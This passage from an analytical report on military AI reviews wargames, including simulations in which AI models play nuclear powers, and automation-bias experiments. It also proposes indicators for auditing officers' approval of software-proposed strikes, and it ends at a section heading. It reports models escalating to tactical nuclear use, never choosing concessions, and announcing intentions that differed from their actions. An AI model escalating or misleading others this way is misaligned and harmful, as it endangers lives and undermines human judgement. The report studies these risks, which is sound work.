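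*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario closest to arms competition. In the first of its two turns, American intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

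Participants disagreed mainly about how much being first would be worth. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. In terms of the two-state game, the first group estimated a high g, the value of being the only fast side. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to quickly assess whether such an advantage was real.

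Nobody plays China in Two Moonshots, so the exercise cannot show how China would respond to an American decision to race. It is closer to a discussion of a scenario than to a wargame. It can show how officials reason from a belief about technology to a policy, and where they lack information. For example, believing in a large first-mover advantage made people more willing to set aside procedures that might have tested that belief.

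RAND's exercises in Europe put governments in a similar position. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis and that governments depended on what the AI developer chose to tell them. In Intelligence Rising, too, governments were constantly catching up with the companies, and participants in Two Moonshots had to judge a company's claim to have built AGI. A finding that recurs under different rules is more credible than one from a single exercise, although many of the organisers and players probably shared the same worries beforehand.

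Organisers can now also have an AI agent play the rival. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an exercise that CSIS ran on 21 July 2026 for members of two US House committees. In a simulated crisis over Taiwan, the members defended American transport networks against an agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

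Each side placed tokens on ten targets, such as ports, railways and AI-based logistics software, and won a target by having at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first attacked West Coast ports. When the members protected the main transport hubs, it added attacks on the commercial software and services that connect them. It then targeted the data used to forecast demand and schedule cargo, which the members had left undefended.

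CSIS recommends that Congress fund more games of this kind. An adaptive opponent is better than a scripted one, but part of this result follows from the rules. If each side has 20 tokens and the defender places two on every target, an attacker who moves second can win four targets by putting five tokens on each. Any competent attacker would find the gaps, whatever doctrine it had studied. The agent's choice of targets is more interesting, but one exercise cannot show whether Beijing would choose the same ones.

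### Games between AI models

When AI models play every side, researchers can run far more games. In one of the first such studies, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some began arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. Another experiment from that period gave models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

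A third comparison, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), had the opposite result. Human players repeatedly raised the stakes and signalled that they were willing to confront China, while the AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The models in all these studies are now old, so the results are mainly useful as a warning against generalising about how "AI" behaves in a crisis.

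The best-known recent games are in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models played the leaders of nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only the affected side knew this was an accident.

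| Share of each model's games that reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, displays or similar signals | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row represents only three cases. In one, Gemini chose full nuclear war. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level, and an accident raised it to the maximum. Across roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

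The finding most relevant to structural change is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a time limit, but in every game with one. A player that expects to lose permanently on a known date has little reason to protect its reputation for restraint or wait for a better opportunity. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a permanent lead in AI might reason similarly. But Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

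Opponents also misread GPT-5.2 because of its earlier restraint. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted only another threat, and GPT-5.2 attacked.

### The player or the rules?

Researchers offer competing explanations for why models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point to the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials' private doubts seldom appear in print. Models are therefore trained on many arguments for escalating and few for accepting defeat.

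League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the rules instead. They had AI models play two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The models avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided war again, without any demonstrations. The game turned nuclear only when Red received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

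League and Dawson played just a few runs of each version, and their set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways. The models at first chose their own goals, and they described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered.

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues gives a further clue, although it is not strictly a wargame, because nobody responds to the model's choice. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the stakes. They gave each prompt to eight models five times each, producing about 380,000 responses.

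In the escalation scenarios, models recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, depending on the model. They recommended nuclear use itself much less often, with Gemini the highest at 1.9 per cent. If a player had a 1.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn of a 16-turn game, about the average length in Payne's study, the chance of using them at least once would be 1 − 0.981¹⁶, or 26 per cent. Payne's models did so in 64 to 86 per cent of their games. Repeated chances alone therefore do not explain his result, so the opponents' moves, the stakes or the list of options must also have contributed. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.2 was the only model tested in the same version in both studies.

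Small changes to the question also changed the answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and the added sentences made three models more likely to choose those options. When the researchers asked the same question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, so a single run with one model is weak evidence even about that model.

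Panda and Reddie make the more basic objection that it is a category error to call a contest between models a wargame, because wargames exist to study human judgement and people still control nuclear weapons. Such contests produce data about language models. League and Dawson accept that, but answer that future decision-makers are more likely to be people working with AI than people alone, so wargames should study both.

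For arms competition, League and Dawson have the better case, since armed forces already use software to propose targets and courses of action. But their argument supports games in which people on both sides consult AI advisers. Contests between models leave out the officer who overrules the software, or who stops checking it because it has been right so far, and both behaviours affect how dangerous automation becomes.

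### Too few games

Sceptics can also object to games with human players, mainly because so few are run. An outcome that occurs in only 61 per cent of games will still appear in all six runs of an exercise about one time in 20, so six out of six does not show that an outcome is almost certain. RAND's published reports on the Day After AGI series cover few runs of each crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four games about rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten games, with 119 participants, about an AI-designed virus. The largest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), draws on 26 games about economic disruption.

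Finding a cause takes many more games than noticing a pattern. Suppose that crises with fast machines end in war 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise identical crises with slow machines 30 per cent of the time. Organisers would need about 42 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 13 players and two hours per game, those 84 games would take almost 2,200 hours of experts' time, more than one and a half times what RAND's whole series had used by autumn 2025.

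Most organisers do not attempt such comparisons. League and Dawson write that most of the games they reviewed that were described as analytic had too few control runs and did not adequately measure statistical significance. They add that games give players a strong bias towards action. Players who have set aside an afternoon want something to happen, whereas officials in a real crisis can often wait a week. This bias is a particular problem in games about escalation, because doing nothing is often the safest move.

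Defenders answer that sceptics judge games by the wrong standard. Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". Panda and Reddie point out that there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so any other method also lacks such data. They also value the reasons players give after the game, which a table of outcomes would not include.

The best defence of wargames is that a single game can show that something is possible. In RAND's game, the players found a way that using uncrewed ships could lead to sailors' deaths, which a planner could previously have ruled out. Each side could explain, or at least defend, the steps it took. Finding one such route is enough to justify looking for an inexpensive precaution, although a single game shows almost nothing about how likely that route is.

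### Telling a discovery from an assumption

A wargame can't show even that a result is possible if its designers built that result into the rules. To check for this, the designers and a few outsiders can easily write down what they expect before anyone plays. If everybody predicted the result, the game may only have produced what it was built to produce, but a result that nobody predicted may be a discovery. Wong's team had at least considered a war that nobody would care about, and the players showed that people could come to care about it.

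A stronger check is to change one feature of the game and play it again. The following versions of RAND's game would test different explanations for the escalation.

| Change | If the crisis still escalates | If it usually stays calm |
|---|---|---|
| Machines act only as fast as people | Speed was not essential, and misunderstanding may be enough | Speed was an important cause |
| Neither side has a set objective | The rivalry itself may be enough | The designers' goals drove the result |
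| New players take one side's seats | No particular group of players was to blame | The first group's temperament mattered |
| A different facilitator rules on the moves | The result does not depend on one person's beliefs | The first facilitator's beliefs shaped it |
| Players can wait without losing turns or status | Players escalate even when patience is free | The format pushed them to act |

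Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated combat vehicles with fully autonomous ones, though they played only two games. The games behind CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* varied how much experienced players knew about the rival's AI. Gaps in that knowledge made escalation more likely, but only once the two sides were fighting below the nuclear level. If this finding holds up, telling a rival about one's military AI would do more to keep a first clash from growing than to prevent it.

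AI players make such comparisons practical. League and Dawson propose using one fixed version of one model in one scenario, and varying only whether it chooses its own goals and whether it picks its moves from a list. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough to show whether the escalation in earlier studies came from the rules. More runs would not remove a bias in the model, however. In their own games about the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game, presumably because the model was repeating history instead of responding to events.

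It would be sensible to have models play hundreds of variations and people replay the few in which a small change to the rules reversed the outcome. The human games could then apply the one-actor test directly by replacing one player at a time and keeping everything else the same. If a crisis escalates no matter who plays the minister, the next step is to check whether real ministers face the same incentives as the players.

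## How could changes in the way decisions are presented be monitored?

The software that officers use to approve strikes can record what was on the screen, how long they looked at it and what they chose, whereas nobody can observe a minister's incentives directly. If competition is gradually moving decisions from people to machines, the software's records might show this before any rules change.

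### Choice architecture

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "choice architecture" in their 2008 book *Nudge*. One of their examples is a school cafeteria, where the order of the dishes affects what children take. The food has to go in some order, so no arrangement is neutral. Thaler and Sunstein call a feature of the arrangement a nudge if it predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's economic incentives.

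Defaults are especially powerful. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had started enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Of these employees, 86 per cent took part, compared with 49 per cent of a similar group who had to sign up, though both groups were equally free to join or stay out.

A commander who uses a decision-support system also chooses from options that someone else has arranged. In both columns of this table, a person formally decides.

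| Feature | Display that favours checking | Display that favours approval |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown | Three courses of action, including waiting | One recommended strike |
| Default | The proposal lapses unless the officer approves it | The strike goes ahead unless the officer stops it |
| Time allowed | As long as the target stays in view | A 60-second countdown |
| Effort to refuse | One click, the same as approving | A written explanation to a superior |

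Thaler and Sunstein said a nudge must be easy to avoid. A countdown or a compulsory explanation makes refusal harder, so the right-hand column includes more than nudges.

Defaults have contributed to deaths in war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. The system's automated identification failed, and the units routinely relied on its automatic settings.

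The people who choose such settings are often neither the developers of the software nor the officers who use it. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) calls them integrators. They include project managers, interface designers and lawyers who fit an AI system into an existing command and make sure its users can interpret and question what it displays. Public debate mostly overlooks them, although one change to a screen can affect every decision officers make with it.

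### How control moves under an unchanged rule

According to the legal journal JUSTICE, AI tools do not alter the Israeli military's principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. A commander can follow that principle without knowing where a recommendation came from. The NZ Herald reported that intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived.

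Changing a setting that the approving officer never sees can also shift control. Suppose software scores 10,000 people on how likely they are to be fighters, and shows officers only those who score above 90. If somebody lowers the threshold to 80, the list might grow from 500 names to 2,000, while each name looks the same on screen. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think something like this happened with Israel's Lavender system. They think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and say that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If so, a record of approval times alone would have missed the most important decision, which was what confidence level to accept.

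The number of proposals matters even if every one is accurate. The laws of war allow an army to strike lawful targets but do not require it to strike them all, and in the past armies left many alone because they could not find them. Shereshevsky (2026) argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that software removes this limit, so an army could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. Shereshevsky presents this as theory and leaves open whether a very hostile army without such software would destroy as much as its analysts could manage.

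Speed may also change what officers regard as normal. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from CIGI, warns that human judgment may become a mere procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* adds that delay may start to look like incompetence. Neither article measures this, but both imply that officers are likely to decide faster and reject fewer recommendations as the software spreads. An armed force could check whether they do.

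### Do people defer to software?

Automation bias means relying on software more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion means relying on it less. Both errors can cause deaths. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

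Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with parts of each hidden. After most answers, an adviser recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and participants could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right.

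People who knew least about AI switched their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with some background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People also switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But these rates include switches after both good and bad advice, so a high rate could mean that people were correcting their mistakes.

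Kahn and colleagues separated the two in 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and education. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets wrongly followed bad advice in 3.9 per cent and the public group in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

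Cadets and the public appeared equally averse to algorithms, with both rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is doubtful. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, which is close to the total of about 524 easy rounds with AI advice that the design should have produced (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer, so keeping that answer was not a rejection. Anyone counting refusals of AI advice in a real headquarters could make the same mistake.

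The cadets paid attention to how much testing they were told the adviser had undergone. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the experimenters called it extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they called it unfinished, but hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. Relying on such a label is sensible if it is true. If an armed force skips tests but still calls an adviser extensively tested, it may mislead well-trained officers because they take testing seriously.

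*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to real targeting. They built a replica of an actual military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information closed the gap and that there was no evidence of automation bias. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether people behave more carefully when researchers are watching.

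Other experiments differ on whether AI advice changes people's judgments. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets film clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and asked them to shoot only at a clear threat. Some clips carried labels of the kind AI produces, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference, though the sample was small and the researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong. By contrast, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that people reversed their judgments about who was an enemy when a robot randomly disagreed with them.

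People may trust software slightly more when it seems human. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, fear that leaders will defer more to AI that appears to reason as people do, even in decisions to go to war. Holbrook and colleagues found only modestly greater trust in their most humanlike virtual robot than in their least humanlike one. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, no participant mentioned blindly following a robot's advice on a military dilemma, but people may not notice or admit doing so.

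*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at two American war colleges about a fictional war. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with people. Lushenko had expected officers to trust AI more if adversaries also used it, but he does not report finding this effect. Competition may therefore work less through officers' opinions than through the procedures and workloads their superiors set.

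These experiments count against the idea that soldiers automatically obey software. They better support the idea that presentation matters, since a label about testing changed cadets' answers and extra detail changed Israeli approvals. The Australian cadets could see the stranger themselves, but an officer reading a list of names often has nothing else to check it against. None of the experiments followed officers through months of real operations with a system that was nearly always right. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people miss more of a system's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so results from one short session could stop holding after months of war.

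### Five indicators

To detect gradual change, an armed force could take the same few measurements every quarter. Five would cover most of what matters:

- **Median time to approve**, from when an officer opens a proposal to when the officer approves it. The median is better than the average, because a proposal left open over lunch barely affects it.
- **Share of proposals refused**, including those that the officer sends back for more evidence.
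- **Options shown per decision**, counting "wait" only if it appears on the screen.
- **Testing waivers granted**, meaning permissions to put a system or update into use without a test that the rules would otherwise require.
- **Approvals per officer**, which shows how much work each person has.

Auditors can calculate all five numbers without knowing who or where the targets were. They should also record every change to a default, a threshold or the steps needed to refuse, so that they can compare the numbers before and after each change.

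### An invented headquarters over four quarters

In a hypothetical example, six officers at one headquarters review strikes that software proposes. An officer must approve each strike, and this rule stays the same all year.

| | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must an officer approve each strike? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposals | 1,500 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
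| Median time to approve | 12 min | 7.5 min | 4.5 min | 3 min |
| Share refused | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Options shown per decision | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Testing waivers granted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Approvals per officer | 200 | 340 | 600 | 950 |

If the median is close to the average and refusals take as long as approvals, each officer spends 50 hours on reviews in every quarter. Officers spend less time on each proposal because the software produces four times as many, not because they are working less.

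A more careful officer could change little. At 12 minutes each, she would review only 250 of her 1,000 proposals in the fourth quarter. The commander could keep the old standard by assigning 24 officers instead of six, or by ignoring most of the proposals. By the one-actor test, the change is structural for the officer but not yet for the commander. It would be structural for the commander too if any replacement faced the same pressure, for example because a rival was striking just as fast. Similar trends in several armed forces would support the view that commanders face such pressure, while a trend in one headquarters may only reflect a shortage of staff.

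The refusal rate may have fallen because the proposals improved. If a fifth of them were bad in the first quarter and a twentieth in the fourth, officers may have caught every bad proposal in both quarters. But if a fifth were still bad in the fourth quarter, officers refused only 300 proposals when 1,200 were bad, so they approved at least 900 strikes that they should have stopped. The table is consistent with either case. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a correct rate for accepting AI advice, and often judge reliance by whether the advice was right.

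Several other explanations would produce a similar trend, and each calls for different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The software has improved | Independent reviewers find fewer mistakes in a random sample of its proposals |
| The targets are easier | More proposals concern tanks in open country and fewer concern houses |
| Another team now removes weak proposals first | That team's records show the missing refusals |
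| The officers have more experience | New officers are still slow with the same kinds of proposals |
| The officers trust the software more | Their reported trust rises before their refusals fall |
| The officers check less | They miss more mistakes that the reviewers already know about |

Users' trust alone can have a large effect on how often they switch to an AI's answer. In the tasks that *Adjust for Trust* (2025) studied, the correlation between the two was between 0.80 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

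A small audit could show whether the good or the bad explanation is right. If 900 of the 5,700 approvals in the fourth quarter were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one about 97 per cent of the time. Finding out which approvals were wrong is difficult, because in war an army often can't visit the site or learn who was there. Reviewers can at least check whether the evidence available at the time justified the strike.

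### Kilian's index

The five indicators describe individual headquarters. Kilian proposes an index for whole countries or the world, similar to the indices that governments and companies use to judge political risk. It has four parts:

- **Diffusion** covers how fast AI improves and how widely it spreads.
- **Integration** covers its adoption by business and by armed forces.
- **Policy** covers whether governments and companies put good rules into practice or refuse to take part.
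- **Dependence** covers how far individuals and organisations rely on AI.

When analysts cannot measure something directly, they would use substitutes, such as press reports and budget data to gauge military adoption. Experts would score the qualitative evidence, and the analysts would convert all the measures to a common scale, such as 1 to 100, before calculating a total.

Kilian's description gives no weights for the four parts, so a government could report no change, more danger or less danger from the same data, depending on the weights it chose. In an invented example, a higher score on any part means more danger, so a high policy score means weak rules. Over one year, a country's diffusion score rises from 40 to 60, integration rises from 50 to 60, policy falls from 60 to 30 as rules get stronger, and dependence stays at 50. With equal weights, the total is 50 in both years. If integration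 counts for half and the other parts share the rest equally, the total rises from 50 to 53. If policy counts for half instead, the total falls from 53 to 43.

Another problem is that press reports of military AI may increase because journalists have become interested, or decrease because an army has become more secretive. Kilian acknowledges that organisational dependence is quite similar to integration, so one change may be counted twice. He also writes that better measures of military dependence on AI would be vital. The indicators from headquarters could help provide them. Until someone justifies the weights, publishing the four parts separately would be more useful than publishing a total, because readers could see which one had changed.

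### Warning signs of a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for statistical signs that a system is close to a tipping point, where a small push moves it into a different state that sustains itself. A lake may stay clear for years as pollution builds up, then turn murky and stay murky even when the pollution falls. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues described a common sign in *Nature*, which is that such a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches the tipping point.

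A simple model shows what to measure. Suppose a quantity is some distance from its normal level, and each week a fraction *a* of that distance remains, plus a new random shock. After four weeks, 6 per cent of a disturbance is left if *a* = 0.5, and 66 per cent if *a* = 0.9. The correlation between one week's value and the next equals *a*, so it rises as recovery slows. The variance of the quantity also rises, because it equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − *a*². It roughly quadruples when *a* goes from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the shocks are no larger.

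Some experimental evidence supports the use of warning signs. In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and his colleagues reported that they slowly changed a lake's food web by adding predatory fish and detected warning signs more than a year before the shift was complete.

Arms competition might have tipping points. In the scenario example with a small speed advantage, mutual restraint and a leftover race were both able to sustain themselves. But the method needs a slow approach to the threshold, shocks of a fairly constant size and many regular measurements, and these conditions hold only partly:

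- The approach may be sudden. In the two-state game, a discovery at a civilian firm could push both states past the threshold at once, with no earlier slowing to detect.
- The shocks change. A new offensive makes approval times vary more, even if officers recover their old habits as quickly as ever.
- National data are scarce. Ten years of quarterly figures provide only 40 points, and frequent software updates may change what those figures mean.

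Searching only through past collapses would also exaggerate how well the method works, because correlation can rise by chance in a stable system. The same problem affects studies of ignored warnings that look only at disasters.

Daily records from one headquarters are more promising. Suppose officers normally spend 12 minutes on each proposal but only 4 during an offensive. They return to 12 minutes within one week after the first offensive, but take three weeks after the second and ten after the third. These longer recoveries would suggest that emergency habits were becoming permanent, and anyone could see this without advanced statistics. They would not show when the habits would become permanent, and a gradual decline without a threshold might give no such warning.

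### Who could collect the data?

The armed force has the best access to the data, because its software can log most of the indicators automatically. In the United States, the monthly progress reports that Hegseth ordered could include refusals and waivers, but the offices that write the reports have little reason to draw attention to careless checking.

Suppliers may hold some of the same records, but they are less independent because they want to keep their customer. Inspectors general, national auditors and parliamentary committees with security clearance are more independent. Allies who use the same software could compare results. Any of them would need records that identify which proposals came from software. The reports to senior Israeli leaders suggest that this information can be lost before it reaches the top.

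Outsiders can see much less, because journalists and watchdogs, as Kilian points out, often lack the access or expertise to audit specialised defence systems. Researchers can still test serving officers on replicas, as the Israeli study did. Such tests would show how officers respond to a given display, but not how many proposals they face in a real week.

Publishing approval times would show an enemy how long it has to move a launcher, and might persuade a rival that it must become faster, just as openness about abilities increases the danger in some race models. To limit these risks, an auditor with security clearance could publish only whether each indicator is rising or falling, or release exact figures after a few years.

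Public incident databases cannot fill the gap. The AI Incident Database, for example, records harms and near-harms involving AI, largely from news reports. A mistaken strike can appear there only if somebody outside the army learns that software contributed to it. The database also omits classified near misses and most cases in which officers failed to act because the software gave no alert. The lawful but much greater destruction that Shereshevsky describes might not count as an incident.

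A count of incidents also leaves out the number of decisions made. If 1,000 decisions lead to 10 incidents one year and 10,000 decisions lead to 20 the next, the count doubles while the rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. In the invented headquarters, the database might contain no incidents all year, because every strike had an officer's approval and nobody had investigated the mistakes.

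### When a measure becomes a target

When superiors reward or punish people based on a number, those people tend to change the number instead of what it stands for. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in monetary policy in 1975.

People can game all five indicators. If officers must spend at least five minutes on each proposal, some will open it and wait without reading it. A minimum refusal rate might lead them to reject good proposals, or lead engineers to add obviously bad ones for them to reject. A supplier can raise the number of options by showing two that nobody would choose, and a ministry can reduce its waivers by removing the tests from the rulebook.

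Using several indicators together makes them harder to game, because a trick that improves one often shows up in another. For example, long approval times look suspicious if officers never open the supporting evidence. Keeping the auditors separate from the people who decide promotions also helps.

The most informative measure would be how many known mistakes officers catch. An army could insert wrong proposals among real ones and count the refusals, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage to test whether screeners notice. If officers caught 45 out of 50 in one quarter and 35 out of 50 in the next, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in 80. Unlike the overall refusal rate, this result would not depend on whether the software had improved.

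Such a test is much more dangerous with weapons than with luggage, because the army could kill someone if it failed to catch a false target. The army would need a separate barrier to remove every planted proposal before it reaches a weapon, and it would have to test that barrier too. The army could avoid the danger by running the test only in exercises, but officers who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than they would in the third month of a war.

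## If a shift is seen in time, what can reduce it?

Once a government sees a harmful shift coming, it can try to change what rivals gain or lose by automating, or it can give each side better reason to trust the other. The two-state game helps to compare these remedies. Let g be the value of being the only fast side, as before. Let a be what each side gets if both automate (previously 1), and b what a state gets if it holds back alone (previously 0). Mutual restraint still earns 3. As long as g is below 3 and a is above b, restraint pays if a state's confidence in its rival, p, meets this condition:

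p > (a − b)/(a − b + 3 − g).

| Remedy | Change in the game | Confidence a state needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | g = 2.5, a = 1, b = 0 | 67% |
| Reduce the gain from automating alone | g falls to 2 | 50% |
| Help a slow state survive a fast rival | b rises to 0.5 | 50% |
| Make mutual automation less dangerous | a rises to 2 | 80% |

The last remedy can backfire because a state with less to fear from mutual automation needs to be more confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself. If two states are each 75 per cent sure that the other will hold back, both would hold back without the safety measure and score 3, but automate with it and score 2. If both were going to automate anyway, the measure raises their scores from 1 to 2. The measure therefore suits weapons that both sides have already automated, such as ship defences, better than weapons that both still leave to people.

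A government can also leave the scores alone and try to raise p itself, which is the purpose of inspections and hotlines.

### Missile defences and the ozone layer

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 reduced the gain from striking first. A country that strikes first faces a weakened retaliation, and if it can shoot down most of the retaliating missiles, a first strike becomes more tempting. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to stay almost undefended against ballistic missiles. Each could protect two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. They also banned missile defences at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers.

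Each side checked the other with its own satellites and promised not to hide anything from them. This worked because missile defences need huge radars that take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated.

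The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended because the United States withdrew, not because either party cheated. Either could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. He wanted defences against terrorists and "rogue states", none of which had signed the treaty. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia renounced the 1993 agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. A pact on military AI between Washington and Beijing could fail in the same way if either came to fear a third country more than it feared the other.

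The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs and later to end it. They also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a government that refused to join lost markets and supplies. In the two-state game, a similar penalty of 1 for automating alone would cut g from 3.5 to 2.5, turning a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which trust can keep both sides from automating.

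Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. Chemical companies developed substitutes, and every country eventually joined. Scientists could check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They used further measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

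### What military AI lacks

| Condition | ABM Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Launchers, interceptors and radars | Tonnes of a few chemicals | Drones and chips, but not copies of software |
| Verification | Satellites | Trade records and air samples | No accepted method for software |
| Few parties | Two states | A small number of producers | A few leading AI developers, but many states and firms that can build drones |

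Military AI also has fewer substitutes than CFCs did, since fibre-optic cable can replace a drone's AI guidance only at short range.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, list three more differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which they take from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. AI is digital, so progress does not depend on large, visible plants. AI also changes so quickly that slow negotiations may produce rules for outdated technology. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out their own policies.

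Nuclear arms control is in decline. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, so diplomats have fewer existing agreements to build on than they had a few years ago.

### Geneva, November 2026

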